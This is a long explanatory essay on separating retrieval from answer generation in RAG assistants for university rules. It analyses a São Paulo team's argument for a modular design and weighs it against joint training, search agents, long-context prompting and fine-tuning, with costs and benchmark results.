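# Separating retrieval from answer generation in assistants for sensitive, frequently updated knowledge bases

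## The argument for separating retrieval from generation

An institutional assistant is a chatbot that answers questions about one organisation's rules, such as who may apply for a grant or which language exam counts for admission. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to continue the text it is given. The assistant's builders must decide where to store the rules. They can rely on a closed-book model, which answers only from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Or they can have the assistant search a knowledge base, the collection of documents it should answer from, each time somebody asks a question. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

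A RAG system has a retriever, which searches the knowledge base for relevant passages, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer from the question and those passages. The design is modular if the builders make the two separately, so that they can test, replace and update one without the other. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, call RAG the default pattern for companies whose assistant must answer from documents that the model's vendor never trained on. Builders adopt the pattern more often than they argue for it. A team at the University of São Paulo did argue for it, in a single paragraph. That paragraph makes most sense after a look at the alternative.

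### How facts get into the weights, and why they stop at a date

In its main training phase a model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this sum as large as possible, where xₜ is the token at position t:

Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

A language model learns facts by learning to predict text, without anyone entering them individually. Text that begins "the capital of Brazil is" tends to continue with "Brasília", so weights that give "Brasília" a high probability there score better on the training objective. The trained model then answers a factual question by producing a likely continuation, which *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) writes as p(answer | question).

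*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes factual knowledge as spread over billions of opaque parameters (weights), which makes any particular fact difficult to inspect, verify or update. Research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) narrows the location somewhat. Factual associations appear to sit in the MLP layers, the blocks that process each token position separately. But those layers hold a large share of all the weights, so a registrar still couldn't open them and correct a fact the way they could correct a line in a file.

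The frequency of a fact in the training text also strongly predicts whether a model will recall it, according to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025). Brazil's capital is named on many web pages, but the language requirement of one graduate programme may appear in only one PDF. A model is therefore less likely to recall the requirement, even if the PDF went online years before training began.

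Developers train a model on text that ends at some date, the knowledge cutoff. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), major updates to a released model are rare, so its knowledge stays fixed until the next release. Some developers don't publish a cutoff, and a published one is only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that the real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one.

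A model trained on text that includes a new rule may still answer from the old one. For example, on 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all 696 districts, so every postal address lost its district line. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 language models on the change. At least 20 showed knowledge of the reform. When asked about an old address, however, 14 of those 20 seldom gave only the new province unless the question included a date or another cue.

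### One question through the pipeline

Gustavo Kuratomi, Paulo Pirozelli, Fabio Cozman and Sarajane Peres, who all work at the University of São Paulo (USP), built and tested a modular assistant for the university, which they describe in *A RAG-Based Institutional Assistant* (2025). They published the paper in November 2024 in the proceedings of ENIAC, a Brazilian conference on artificial intelligence, and its best-known version dates from January 2025. USP has about 97,000 students, 42 teaching and research units and 229 graduate programmes. The team built the knowledge base from 866 documents on the university's website, covering January 2023 to May 2024 and including the statute, general regulations, resolutions and ordinances. They meant to include only university-wide rules, not those of single institutes, campuses or departments.

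One item in their test set concerns the deadline by which master's students must show that they know English. In translation, the supporting clause, V.1, gives master's students up to 12 months from enrolment and requires doctoral students to show proficiency when they enrol. Suppose a new student types, "I've just started a master's. When do I have to hand in my English certificate?"

Before a student asks anything, the builders cut every document into chunks, short pieces that the retriever can find individually. Kuratomi and colleagues tried chunks of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 characters, and the smallest size produced 4,780 chunks. A cut can fall in the middle of a rule, leaving "12 months from enrolment" in one chunk and "for the Master's" in the next. To reduce this risk, the team added neighbouring text to each chunk, using 200 characters on either side for the 2,000-character size. Larger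 chunks keep more of a rule's context together, but fewer of them fit into the generator's input. Chunking is optional. *Marcel* (Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for applicants to Marburg University in Germany whose builders left its 249 web pages whole to preserve context.

The chunks go into an index, the searchable store, and there are two common ways to search it. Keyword search compares words. Its standard method, BM25, gives chunk c a score for question q by adding up a contribution from every word w in the question:

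score(q, c) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, c) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(w, c) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |c| / L) ]

f(w, c) is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |c| is the chunk's length, and L is the average chunk length. IDF(w) is large for words that few chunks contain, so "English" counts for more than "have". The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula penalizes long chunks. In the student's question, "English" and "master's" match clause V.1, but "certificate" adds nothing to the score because the clause uses "proficiency" instead.

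Embeddings are meant to close that gap. An embedding model is a neural network, usually much smaller than the generator, that turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The builders run it over every chunk in advance. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the retriever compares that vector with the chunk vectors by dot product, multiplying the numbers position by position and adding up the results.

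In a toy example with three numbers per vector, the question is (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), clause V.1 is (0.7, 0.2, 0.6) and a parking rule is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The clause scores 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.88 and the parking rule scores 0.08 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.27, so the clause ranks higher even if it shares very few words with the question.

The retriever sorts the chunks by score and passes the top k to the generator, whichever scoring method it uses. Kuratomi and colleagues tried k = 3, 5 and 8. If clause V.1 ranks ninth and k is 8, the generator never receives it.

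The last step is to build the prompt, the text that goes into the generator. It contains the student's question, the k chunks with the title and date of the document each came from, some background on the university, and instructions for the task. The generator then writes its answer, which here should be 12 months. Its weights do not change at any point. If USP shortened the deadline to six months, the builders would only have to replace one document and recompute the vectors for its chunks.

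The example's reference answer gives 12 months as the deadline for master's courses "at USP", as though one rule covered the whole university, but each programme sets its own. The paper does not discuss this. USP's *Regulamento do Programa de Pós-Graduação Interunidades em Bioengenharia da EESC/IQSC/FMRP* (2023) requires proof of English at enrolment from master's students as well. The 2021 computer science rules at IME-USP, the university's mathematics and statistics institute, give both master's and doctoral students 18 months. Fuvest's *Manual do Exame de Proficiência em Línguas Estrangeiras* (2023), the handbook for a language exam that USP programmes use, allows for proof at application, at enrolment or later, depending on the programme's rules.

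Both sets of programme rules put the language requirement under heading V.1. The clause in the test set has the same number, so it very probably comes from one programme's regulation too. A bioengineering applicant who received the test set's answer would arrive at enrolment without the certificate, even if every component had worked as designed.

### The argument in four premises

Kuratomi and colleagues explain their choice of design by "two main factors", the changing documents and the sensitive questions. Set out as premises, the reasoning runs like this:

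1. The documents change often, because the university regularly adds new ones.
2. An end-to-end model, one that its builders train as a single whole, would need constant retraining to keep up.
3. Some questions are sensitive, such as those about eligibility for financial aid, so retrieval and generation must both be precise.
4. Separate parts, one for finding documents and one for writing answers, give "greater control and accuracy at each stage".

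Therefore the modular design is preferable for an assistant of this kind.

These are two arguments for the same conclusion. Premises 1 and 2 concern upkeep, and would hold even for trivial rules about bicycle parking if they kept changing. Premises 3 and 4 concern the quality of the answers, and would hold for a serious subject even if its rules had not changed in decades. An institution might accept one argument and reject the other.

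The upkeep half of the argument also proves less than it seems to, because it supports only keeping the rules outside the weights, where people can edit them. A system can read the rules from documents even if its retriever and generator are trained together, depending on what "end-to-end" covers. Only premise 4 supports building the two parts separately.

The argument also relies on the premise that builders can keep adding documents to the database without retraining anything. This premise is unnumbered because the team states it elsewhere in the paper. The comparison in premise 2 depends on it, because expensive retraining is a reason not to store knowledge in the weights only if updating the database is cheaper. Trienes and colleagues rely on the same point at Marburg, where a program copies the university's web pages into the knowledge base and can be rerun to pick up changed admission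 requirements.

This reasoning has since become official advice in Brazil. gov.br's *Implementação de Sistemas de IA com RAG* (2026), a technical guide for public bodies, recommends RAG for knowledge bases that change frequently, such as those containing regulations, public policies and case law. It adds that people can trace an answer back to its source document, a reason Kuratomi and colleagues mention only in their introduction.

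### Two meanings of "sensitive"

In this debate, "sensitive" can mean confidential or consequential, and Kuratomi and colleagues use it in both senses. Early in the paper, they write of private documents and of contexts that "involve sensitive information", which some people should not see. In the paragraph that justifies the design, the sensitive topic is eligibility for financial aid, and the worry is precision, since a mistake can lose somebody money or a place on a course.

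Confidentiality and the risk of harm from a wrong answer often occur separately. The English deadline is public, yet a wrong answer about it can cause a student to lose an enrolment. A list of staff home addresses is confidential even if an error in it would do little harm. A question about financial aid usually involves both, because the rule is public and the applicant's family income is private.

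Premise 3 relies only on the consequential sense. The team's knowledge base consisted of documents the university had already published on its website, so confidentiality was not a concern.

The gov.br guide uses "sensitive" to mean confidential, as with personal data, classified information and trade secrets. It argues that such material should stay out of a model's weights because it is hard to remove later, whereas a separate store lets an institution filter documents by who is asking and delete them when required. This amounts to a fifth premise that the original four don't cover. Premises 1 and 2 don't apply to a confidential file that never changes, but there is still good reason to keep it out of the weights. The original argument comes closest to this point with the word "control" in premise 4, which Kuratomi and colleagues use only in a general sense.

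Trienes and colleagues report that privacy law also obliges many universities to run their assistants on their own machines. A university can host a closed-book model just as well, so this requirement does not favour retrieval.

### Which premises could fail

Premise 1 is true of some collections and false of others. At USP, single rules can last a long time. The bioengineering regulation of June 2023 and USP's *Regulamento do Programa de Pós-Graduação em Letras (Literatura Portuguesa)* (2024) each replaced one from October 2014. But USP has 229 graduate programmes on their own timetables, so something in the collection is nearly always changing. Both regulations also allow up to 12 months for opting into the new rules, so the old text presumably still binds some students for a while, and deleting it would make the assistant wrong about the rules that apply to them.

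gov.br accepts that fine-tuning (further training an existing model on the institution's material) may be more efficient than RAG when the knowledge is stable and well defined. For a few dozen short documents, it suggests putting them all in the prompt, without a retriever.

Premise 2 is a claim about the cost of current training methods, and better methods could make it false. It also depends on what counts as "constant" change. Rules that change twice a year would require two rounds of training a year, which an institution might find tolerable. Kuratomi and colleagues did not test the premise. They computed their embeddings once and stored them in a static database, so the system they evaluated never had to incorporate a new document.

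Part of premise 3 is a value judgement that no experiment could overturn, that a mistake about financial aid is worse than a mistake about library opening hours. The premise also depends on two matters of fact, how often people ask an assistant such questions and whether they act on its answers. The paper has no evidence on either, because the team generated all 592 test questions by prompting GPT-4, an OpenAI model, with chunks of the documents, rather than collecting questions from students.

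The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest premise to challenge. Its claim about control follows largely from the modular design, because builders can read the chunks that the retriever returned, see whether a bad answer began there, and replace the retriever without changing the generator. Its claim about accuracy does not follow in the same way. Guruprakash and Krithika point out that RAG moves the reliability problem to the retriever, and that a model given the wrong passage "will faithfully quote the wrong passage". The bioengineering applicant who was given another programme's deadline is an example.

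The claim of "greater accuracy" also depends on what the modular design is compared with. Kuratomi and colleagues ran their generators with retrieved chunks and again with no documents, so they compared the modular design with closed-book models but not with a jointly trained retriever and generator.

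## What counts as modular and what counts as end-to-end

Kuratomi and colleagues use "end-to-end" for two different kinds of system. In their review of earlier work, the term describes the original RAG system of 2020, whose builders trained a retriever and a generator together. When they justify their own design, it describes a model that would need constant retraining as the documents change. The builders of the 2020 system showed in an experiment that they could give it new documents without further training. The objection about retraining therefore applies to closed-book models but not to jointly trained ones.

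A closed-book model answers only from its weights, so it needs a lot of them, and new ones for every new rule. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the 2020 RAG system, compared it with T5, a closed-book model from Google with 11 billion weights. Both were tested on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and scored by exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. T5 scored 36.6 at best, while the RAG system scored 44.5 with 626 million weights and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

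### How joint training works

A few months before that paper, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, had trained a retriever together with a model that copies its answer out of a passage. Nobody tells such a system which passage contains the answer. It tries several and averages over them:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x, and z is a passage. The retriever assigns the passage the probability p(z | x), and the generator assigns the answer the probability p(y | x, z), given the question and the passage. As in an ordinary embedding search, the retriever computes f(x, z), the dot product of the question's vector and the passage's vector. It then converts these dot products to probabilities with p(z | x) = exp f(x, z) / Σ_z′ exp f(x, z′). Summing over millions of passages would take too long, so both teams summed over only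 the top five to ten.

Training adjusts the weights to raise log p(y | x) for the correct answer. Both factors in the sum depend on trainable weights, so a wrong answer changes the retriever as well as the generator. Guu and colleagues worked out how strongly one training step pushes the score of each passage up or down:

r(z) = [ p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − 1 ] · p(z | x)

The push is upward if the passage makes the correct answer more likely than average across the passages. For the student's question about the English certificate, the correct answer is 12 months. Suppose the retriever gives probability 0.2 to clause V.1, 0.5 to a clause about doctoral enrolment and 0.3 to a parking rule. The generator gives "12 months" a probability of 0.9 with V.1 as input and 0.1 with either of the others. The average is then p(y | x) = 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.26. The push on V.1 is (0.9 / 0.26 − 1) · 0.2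 = +0.49, while the doctoral clause gets −0.31 and the parking rule −0.18. The retriever will therefore give V.1 a higher probability next time, even though nobody marked it as the right passage.

The same formula shows how training can stall. If the generator gives the answer the same probability whichever passage it reads, then p(y | x, z) equals p(y | x) for every z, every push is zero, and the retriever learns nothing. This is most likely at the start, when an untrained retriever returns unrelated passages. The generator learns to ignore them, and the retriever then cannot improve. Guu and colleagues call this a "vicious cycle". They avoided it by first training the retriever on an easier task, finding the passage that a given sentence came from.

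Kuratomi and colleagues mention this fragility as a weakness of the 2020 RAG system. That's only partly fair, because Lewis and colleagues started with a retriever already trained to find passages that answer questions. Their retriever did collapse in early experiments on tasks such as story writing, returning the same documents for every input, which the generator then ignored. They suggest that such tasks may depend less on facts, or that long target texts may give the retriever a weaker training signal. Questions about rules have short, factual answers, so training on them should be less likely to cause this collapse.

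Joint training also makes the index go stale. A document encoder computes the passage vectors in advance, and every training step that changes the encoder leaves the stored vectors slightly out of date. REALM (Guu et al.) had about 13 million passages, too many to embed again after each step, so it rebuilt the index in a parallel job roughly every 500 steps. It used the slightly old index only to pick candidates, then recomputed their scores with the current weights. When REALM refreshed the index 30 times less often, exact match on Natural Questions fell from 38.2 to 28.7.

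Lewis and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the document encoder and the index, and training only the question encoder and the generator. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) reports that Atlas, a later system, refreshed its index every 1,000 steps, and notes that repeated re-indexing quickly becomes impractical for collections of a trillion tokens.

This burden would be small for a university, since USP's 4,780 chunks are less than a two-thousandth of REALM's collection. Getting enough training data would be harder. Lewis and colleagues trained on 79,169 question–answer pairs from Natural Questions alone, whereas the São Paulo team had only its 592 test questions.

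### Swapping the index

To show that their system could be updated without retraining, Lewis and colleagues built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another as of December 2018. They listed 82 political offices whose holder had changed between those dates and asked the system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index, keeping the model's weights the same.

| Index | Correct for 2016 office-holders | Correct for 2018 office-holders |
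|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The answers changed with the index. The test was small and used one question template, and about three in ten answers were wrong even with the matching index. It still refutes premise 2, the claim about constant retraining, for this kind of end-to-end system.

The swap does not remove what the model's weights already hold. Guu and colleagues tried the same thing with REALM, moving from a 2018 to a 2020 copy of Wikipedia. The model could then fill in the actress Jennifer Lawrence's name in a sentence about her production company, which had no Wikipedia page in the older copy. But it completed "___ is the prime minister of United Kingdom" with "Thatcher" on both copies, about thirty years after she left office. They suspect this is because her name appears very often in Wikipedia. In the 2020 RAG system, the generator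 also correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This helps on a trivia test, but in an assistant for current rules it means the generator can supply an answer that is not in the knowledge base.

### Two choices that the word runs together

A builder has to decide whether to keep the knowledge outside the weights, and, separately, whether to train and control the parts of the system one at a time. "End-to-end" can refer to either decision. The main designs combine them as follows:

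| Design | Rules kept outside the weights | Parts the builders can change separately |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book model | No | None |
| Jointly trained retriever and generator | Yes | The documents; changing either model may mean retraining both |
| Independently built retriever and generator | Yes | Documents, retriever and generator |
| Search agent trained to write its own queries | Yes | Documents and search engine, but not the query writing |
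| Whole collection in the prompt | Yes | Documents and generator; there is no retriever |

Methods such as RING write documents into a model's weights, so they store knowledge in the same place as a closed-book model. Every other design in the table lets builders change the documents without changing the weights, so the choice among those designs depends on premise 4, which concerns control and accuracy.

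The evidence on accuracy favours joint training a little or not at all. When Lewis and colleagues froze the retriever and trained only the generator, exact match on Natural Questions was 41.2, against 44.0 with joint training. But their frozen retriever had no training of its own for the task beyond what it started with. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made the fairer comparison, in which both parts get extra training, either separately or together. They averaged over four pairings of small embedding models with generators of 7 to 8 billion weights:

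| Fine-tuning | HotpotQA exact match | HotpotQA hours | PopQA exact match | PopQA hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Retriever and generator separately | 29.3 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 3.2 |
| Jointly (better of two methods) | 29.5 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 8.0 |

HotpotQA has questions that need two passages, and PopQA asks about entities that range from famous to obscure. Joint training gained at most one point and took about twice as long or more. It produced better retrievers, which found 33.1% of the labelled passages on PopQA against 30.8%, but the answers improved little. But separate training requires somebody to label which passage answers each question. The São Paulo test set has such labels because the team generated every question from a known chunk, whereas a log of real student questions would lack them.

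So independent parts are not more accurate than jointly trained ones, but an institution gives up very little accuracy by choosing them. The remaining reason to choose them is control, which can also improve accuracy indirectly by showing builders what to fix. *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026) describes a program that tunes RAG systems by attributing every failed question in a trial to retrieval or to generation, then changing the configuration. On a collection of healthcare documents, the resulting systems reached a median accuracy of 77%, compared with 71.5% for the best rival tuning method, at 58% of that method's cost per question. The program can trace failures this way only because it can inspect the passages retrieved before the answer is generated.

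### A generator trained to read retrieved passages

Fine-tuning the generator on retrieved passages looks like a step towards an end-to-end model, because the builders are training weights on the institution's material. This training can teach the model to cope with what a real retriever returns. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) explains that ordinary language models learn without a retriever and can be easily distracted by irrelevant passages.

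Lawton and colleagues also measured this. With the retriever unchanged, fine-tuning the generator alone raised exact match from 10.3 to 28.4 on HotpotQA and from 12.6 to 32.1 on PopQA, which is most of the gain on HotpotQA and about two-thirds on PopQA. Some of this is probably the model learning to answer in the short form that exact match rewards. On PopQA, the retriever found only 17.4% of the labelled passages, yet the generator answered 32.1% of the questions correctly. Either unlabelled passages also contained the answers or the generator was drawing on its weights, and the study doesn't separate these.

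The design is still modular because the documents stay outside the weights and the builders can replace the retriever, although the generator may do worse with passages unlike those it trained on. The builders would need to repeat the fine-tuning if the type of question changed, but not each time the university issued a resolution. An institution that wants to avoid fine-tuning after every rule change should check that the generator has learned to read passages and hasn't memorized last year's rules from its training data.

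### Search agents

A fixed pipeline sends the student's own words to the retriever once. A search agent is a language model that decides whether to search, writes the queries, reads the results and can search again before it answers. Some agents do this because of instructions in their prompt. *Search-R1* (2025) trains the behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model generates many sequences of reasoning and searching, and training reinforces those that end in a correct answer. Its average relative improvement over RAG baselines was 41% with one language model and 20% with another, using the same retriever and training data.

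An agent that can search more than once suits institutional questions quite well. If a student asks about a "certificate" but the relevant clause says "proficiency", the agent can try both words. It could also find the general rule first and then search for the student's own programme.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Search-R1's query writing as "trained end-to-end", which gives the term a third meaning. The training runs from the question to the final answer, but the documents remain outside the model's weights and the search engine is a separate program. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that an agent chooses what to retrieve, "but never what exists to be retrieved". The institution still maintains the collection, so the argument about updating applies equally to agents and fixed pipelines.

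Builders lose control over query writing because it now shares its weights with answer writing. They can still spot a bad query in a log, but retraining the model to write better queries may also change how it answers. *Agentic-R* (2026) goes further and trains the agent and the retriever in alternation, so that each adapts to the other. Search-R1 was trained with one retriever and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and it is an open question whether what it learned carries over to a collection that changes every month. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* lists a benchmark with a private or growing collection among the things the field still lacks.

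Agents also do worse than fixed pipelines at some tasks. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared them with a fixed pipeline with several improvements, such as a second model to re-rank the retrieved passages. The agents were better at working out what users wanted in well-defined domains and at rewriting queries. The fixed pipeline was more reliable in broad or noisy domains and better at picking out the most relevant documents. The agents cost up to 3.6 times as much. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* discusses an earlier system that took 3.08 seconds for a question with one retrieval step and 27.18 seconds with several. Using several steps on questions that needed only one made the answers slightly worse as well as slower. Many questions to a registrar's office need only one clause from one document, so a single search is the sensible default for those.

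### Putting the whole collection in the prompt

The opposite approach is to have no retriever. Newer models accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some accept a million or more, so a builder can paste in every document and let the model find the relevant part. Updates are simple because there is no index to rebuild. This design keeps all the knowledge outside the weights but isn't modular in the sense of premise 4, so it is the clearest example of making one of these choices without the other.

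Advocates of putting source documents directly in a long prompt point out that a retriever can lose information before the generator receives any text. *LongR* (2026) trains models to consult evidence within a long prompt, with no chunking or embedding. It outperformed both simple RAG and search agents on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured the loss from retrieval on questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. With ten chunks per question, the retriever found at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. Three recent models answered 44–60% of the questions correctly from retrieved chunks and 78–86% from a long prompt. This gap exaggerates the advantage of long prompts because the prompt always contained the right articles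 plus 20 others, while the retriever had to search all 609.

In a fairer test, both methods worked from the same 11 scientific papers, and each question identified its paper by an author's surname or a few words of the title. The long prompt still scored higher for all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to two to five of the 38 answerable questions. Retrieval did worse partly because a paragraph cut out of a paper no longer shows which paper it came from. When Banerjee and colleagues added the title and abstract back to each retrieved paragraph, four of the five models improved.

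University rules have the same weakness. A clause that gives a deadline may not name its programme, so the bioengineering applicant could get the wrong deadline. Adding the programme's name to every chunk before indexing takes less work than abandoning retrieval. Banerjee and colleagues also did not try combining keyword search with embeddings, or rewriting queries. They reject the conclusion that long prompts replace RAG.

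Size is the more basic limit. The São Paulo chunks total roughly 1.1 million words, including overlaps, and Portuguese text usually has more tokens than words, so the collection would probably not fit in a one-million-token window. Even if it fit, the model would have to process all of it for each question unless the builders stored the intermediate results. *CorpusQA* (2026) tested models directly on collections of up to one million tokens, but used retrieval and other aids at four and ten million, which were too large for any available model to process at once. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) concerns a collection of fewer than a hundred chunks, small enough for its developers to try both methods.

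Accuracy can also drop well before the context window is full. *UNREAL* (2026) uses the internal representations of a frozen language model to select relevant passages, then gives only those passages to the same model. On NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the relevant sentence share few words, this selection raised accuracy from 1.0% to 24.83% at 128,000 tokens. For texts of about 32,000 tokens or more, it also took less computation than reading the full text. UNREAL further blurs the line between modular and end-to-end, because it retrieves passages but has no separate retriever to replace.

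Long prompts deteriorate fastest on questions about the collection as a whole, such as which existing rules a new resolution contradicts. These are also the questions for which long prompts look most attractive, because a retriever that returns five chunks is poorly suited to them. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on 22 tasks and lengthened the input from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On tasks that a single pass through the documents can solve, such as finding a fact, the average score fell by 13%, from 0.910 to 0.788. On tasks that mostly require comparing documents with each other, it fell by 40%, from 0.851 to 0.511. The number of comparisons explains the difference. A search for contradictions involves 4,950 pairs among 100 documents and 374,545 among USP's 866.

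### How much to leave to the weights

Keeping knowledge outside the weights is partly a matter of degree, since every generator brings some knowledge of its own. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied how the two sources trade off. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion weights from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and gave them searchable stores of different sizes drawn from the same kind of text. The retriever was the same throughout and returned five passages per question. They then fitted this formula to the results on each of nine question sets:

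L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N / 10⁹)^(−δ) · ((D / N) / 10)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η · R / 10⁹)

L is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer, so lower is better. N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. P(N, D) is the value of L without retrieval, and the rest of the formula is the reduction from retrieval. If δ is positive, retrieval helps larger models less, and if ζ is positive, it helps less when a model has had more training relative to its size. Both were positive on seven of the nine question sets. The exceptions, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, depend more on reasoning than on looking up facts.

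That suggests retrieval matters less as models improve, but the result depends on the measure. On the multiple-choice sets, retrieval increased the number of correct answers more for the larger and better-trained models. For small models, retrieved text made the right answer more probable but less often made it the most probable option. The number of correct answers is the better measure for deciding whether an assistant needs documents.

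A store with one token per model weight already gave a median of 91% of the largest gain observed. This figure has little relevance to a university, whose collection is far smaller and helps a student only if it contains the rule they need.

Singh and colleagues filled some stores with the models' own training data. For models with at least 728 million weights, retrieval from these stores gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. A university whose website is already in a model's training data would therefore still have good reason to supply the documents. The experiment used general web text and models with up to 3 billion weights. It did not test facts that had changed since training, where the stored text would contradict what the model had learned.

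## What it costs to put new documents into a model's weights

Premise 2, the claim about constant retraining, counts against a closed-book model only if each round of training is expensive. Kuratomi and colleagues don't report the cost of a round, but their corpus statistics are enough to estimate it.

### The price of a training run

To add a new deadline to a model's weights, a university would fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch. The computation required would depend on the size of the model and the length of the text. The USP chunks total about 1.13 million words, or 1.7 million tokens if a Portuguese word averages 1.5 tokens. A model usually needs several passes over new text to learn it. In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) made eight passes over the documents they wanted a model to learn. Eight passes over the USP chunks would come to about 13.5 million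 tokens.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights, that gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (13.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

A GPU, the kind of chip developers use for training, would finish in about 27 minutes at a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Commercial prices are low too. Costbench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* lists $0.48 to $8 per million training tokens at Together AI, which hosts open models, and $3 to $25 at OpenAI. Eight passes over the whole USP collection would therefore cost $6 to $108 at Together AI or $41 to $338 at OpenAI. One changed document of average length would cost less than 40 cents even at the highest price. Preparing the data costs more, and Costbench puts it at $2,000. Reinforcement learning is also more expensive. OpenAI's *Billing guide for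 the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a rate of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, a reasoning model.

Fine-tuning can run on modest hardware. For the student project *Using Custom Data to Train and Evaluate Chatbots with Existing AI Tools*, Chhetri (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 520 questions and answers about computer science programmes at Weber State University in Utah. Training took 696 seconds on a T4, a small GPU available through Google Colab.

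An institution could afford to put new documents into a model's weights every week. It's harder to make sure the model then gives the new rules and still gives all the others correctly.

### Four ways to change a rule

Suppose that USP shortens the English deadline for master's students from 12 months to six, and that the model has already learned the old deadline. Full fine-tuning continues the model's original training on the new resolution. Each step adjusts all the weights θ to reduce the prediction error L on that text, with η setting the size of the step:

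θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Training on the resolution makes the model more likely to complete the resolution's sentence with "six months". The model may still answer "12 months" when a student words the question differently, so builders usually train on questions and answers as well as documents. Chhetri got weaker results from training on restated passages than from training on question–answer pairs. This means a person or another model has to write questions about each new rule.

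A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an attention matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many. A variant called QLoRA saves further memory by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each. If an update goes badly, the builders can discard the adapter and still have the original model. But a small correction can hold only a limited number of new facts. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less.

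Continued pretraining uses plain documents without questions, often in large quantities. To protect what the model already knows, builders can add replay, which means mixing in older training text with a weight of λ:

L = (1 − λ) · L_new + λ · L_old

Lin and colleagues describe replay as popular and effective, but they object that a model has to train on more and more old text as it learns more. If that text includes last year's university documents, replay will also teach the model the outdated 12-month deadline again. To prevent this, the builders would first have to find and remove every superseded passage, which is much the same work that a searchable collection needs.

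Knowledge editing tries to change one fact directly. Each of the MLP layers, which seem to hold a model's facts, multiplies an incoming vector k by a weight matrix W. Say that k represents the master's deadline and that Wk steers the model towards "12 months". The editor wants the layer to produce a different vector v*, which steers the model towards "six months". The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this is

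ΔW = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

But the layer uses the same matrix for every other input, so the edit also shifts the output for another vector k′, by (v* − Wk) · (kᵀk′) / (kᵀk). If k is (1, 0) and the doctoral deadline has the vector k′ = (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 0.6. The doctoral answer then gets 60% of the shift towards "six months", although nobody has changed the doctoral rule. Practical editing methods include safeguards for other facts, but Xu and colleagues consider these methods limited to single, self-contained statements. A new programme regulation changes many rules at once and may keep the old ones in force for some students.

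None of these methods is well suited to removing a rule that the university repeals without replacing it. The builders can delete a document from an index, but training a model requires text, so they would have to write statements that the rule no longer exists.

### Why new training damages old knowledge

An ordinary training step, like an edit, changes a layer's weights by the product of an error signal and the incoming vector, so it also changes the layer's output for related inputs. During the original training, old facts kept reappearing, so the model could repair the damage. Fine-tuning text contains only the new material, so the damage accumulates. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

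Lin and colleagues measured how learning new facts affects a model's answers to unrelated questions. They taught 1.3-billion-parameter models 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested them on Natural Questions. The score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA.

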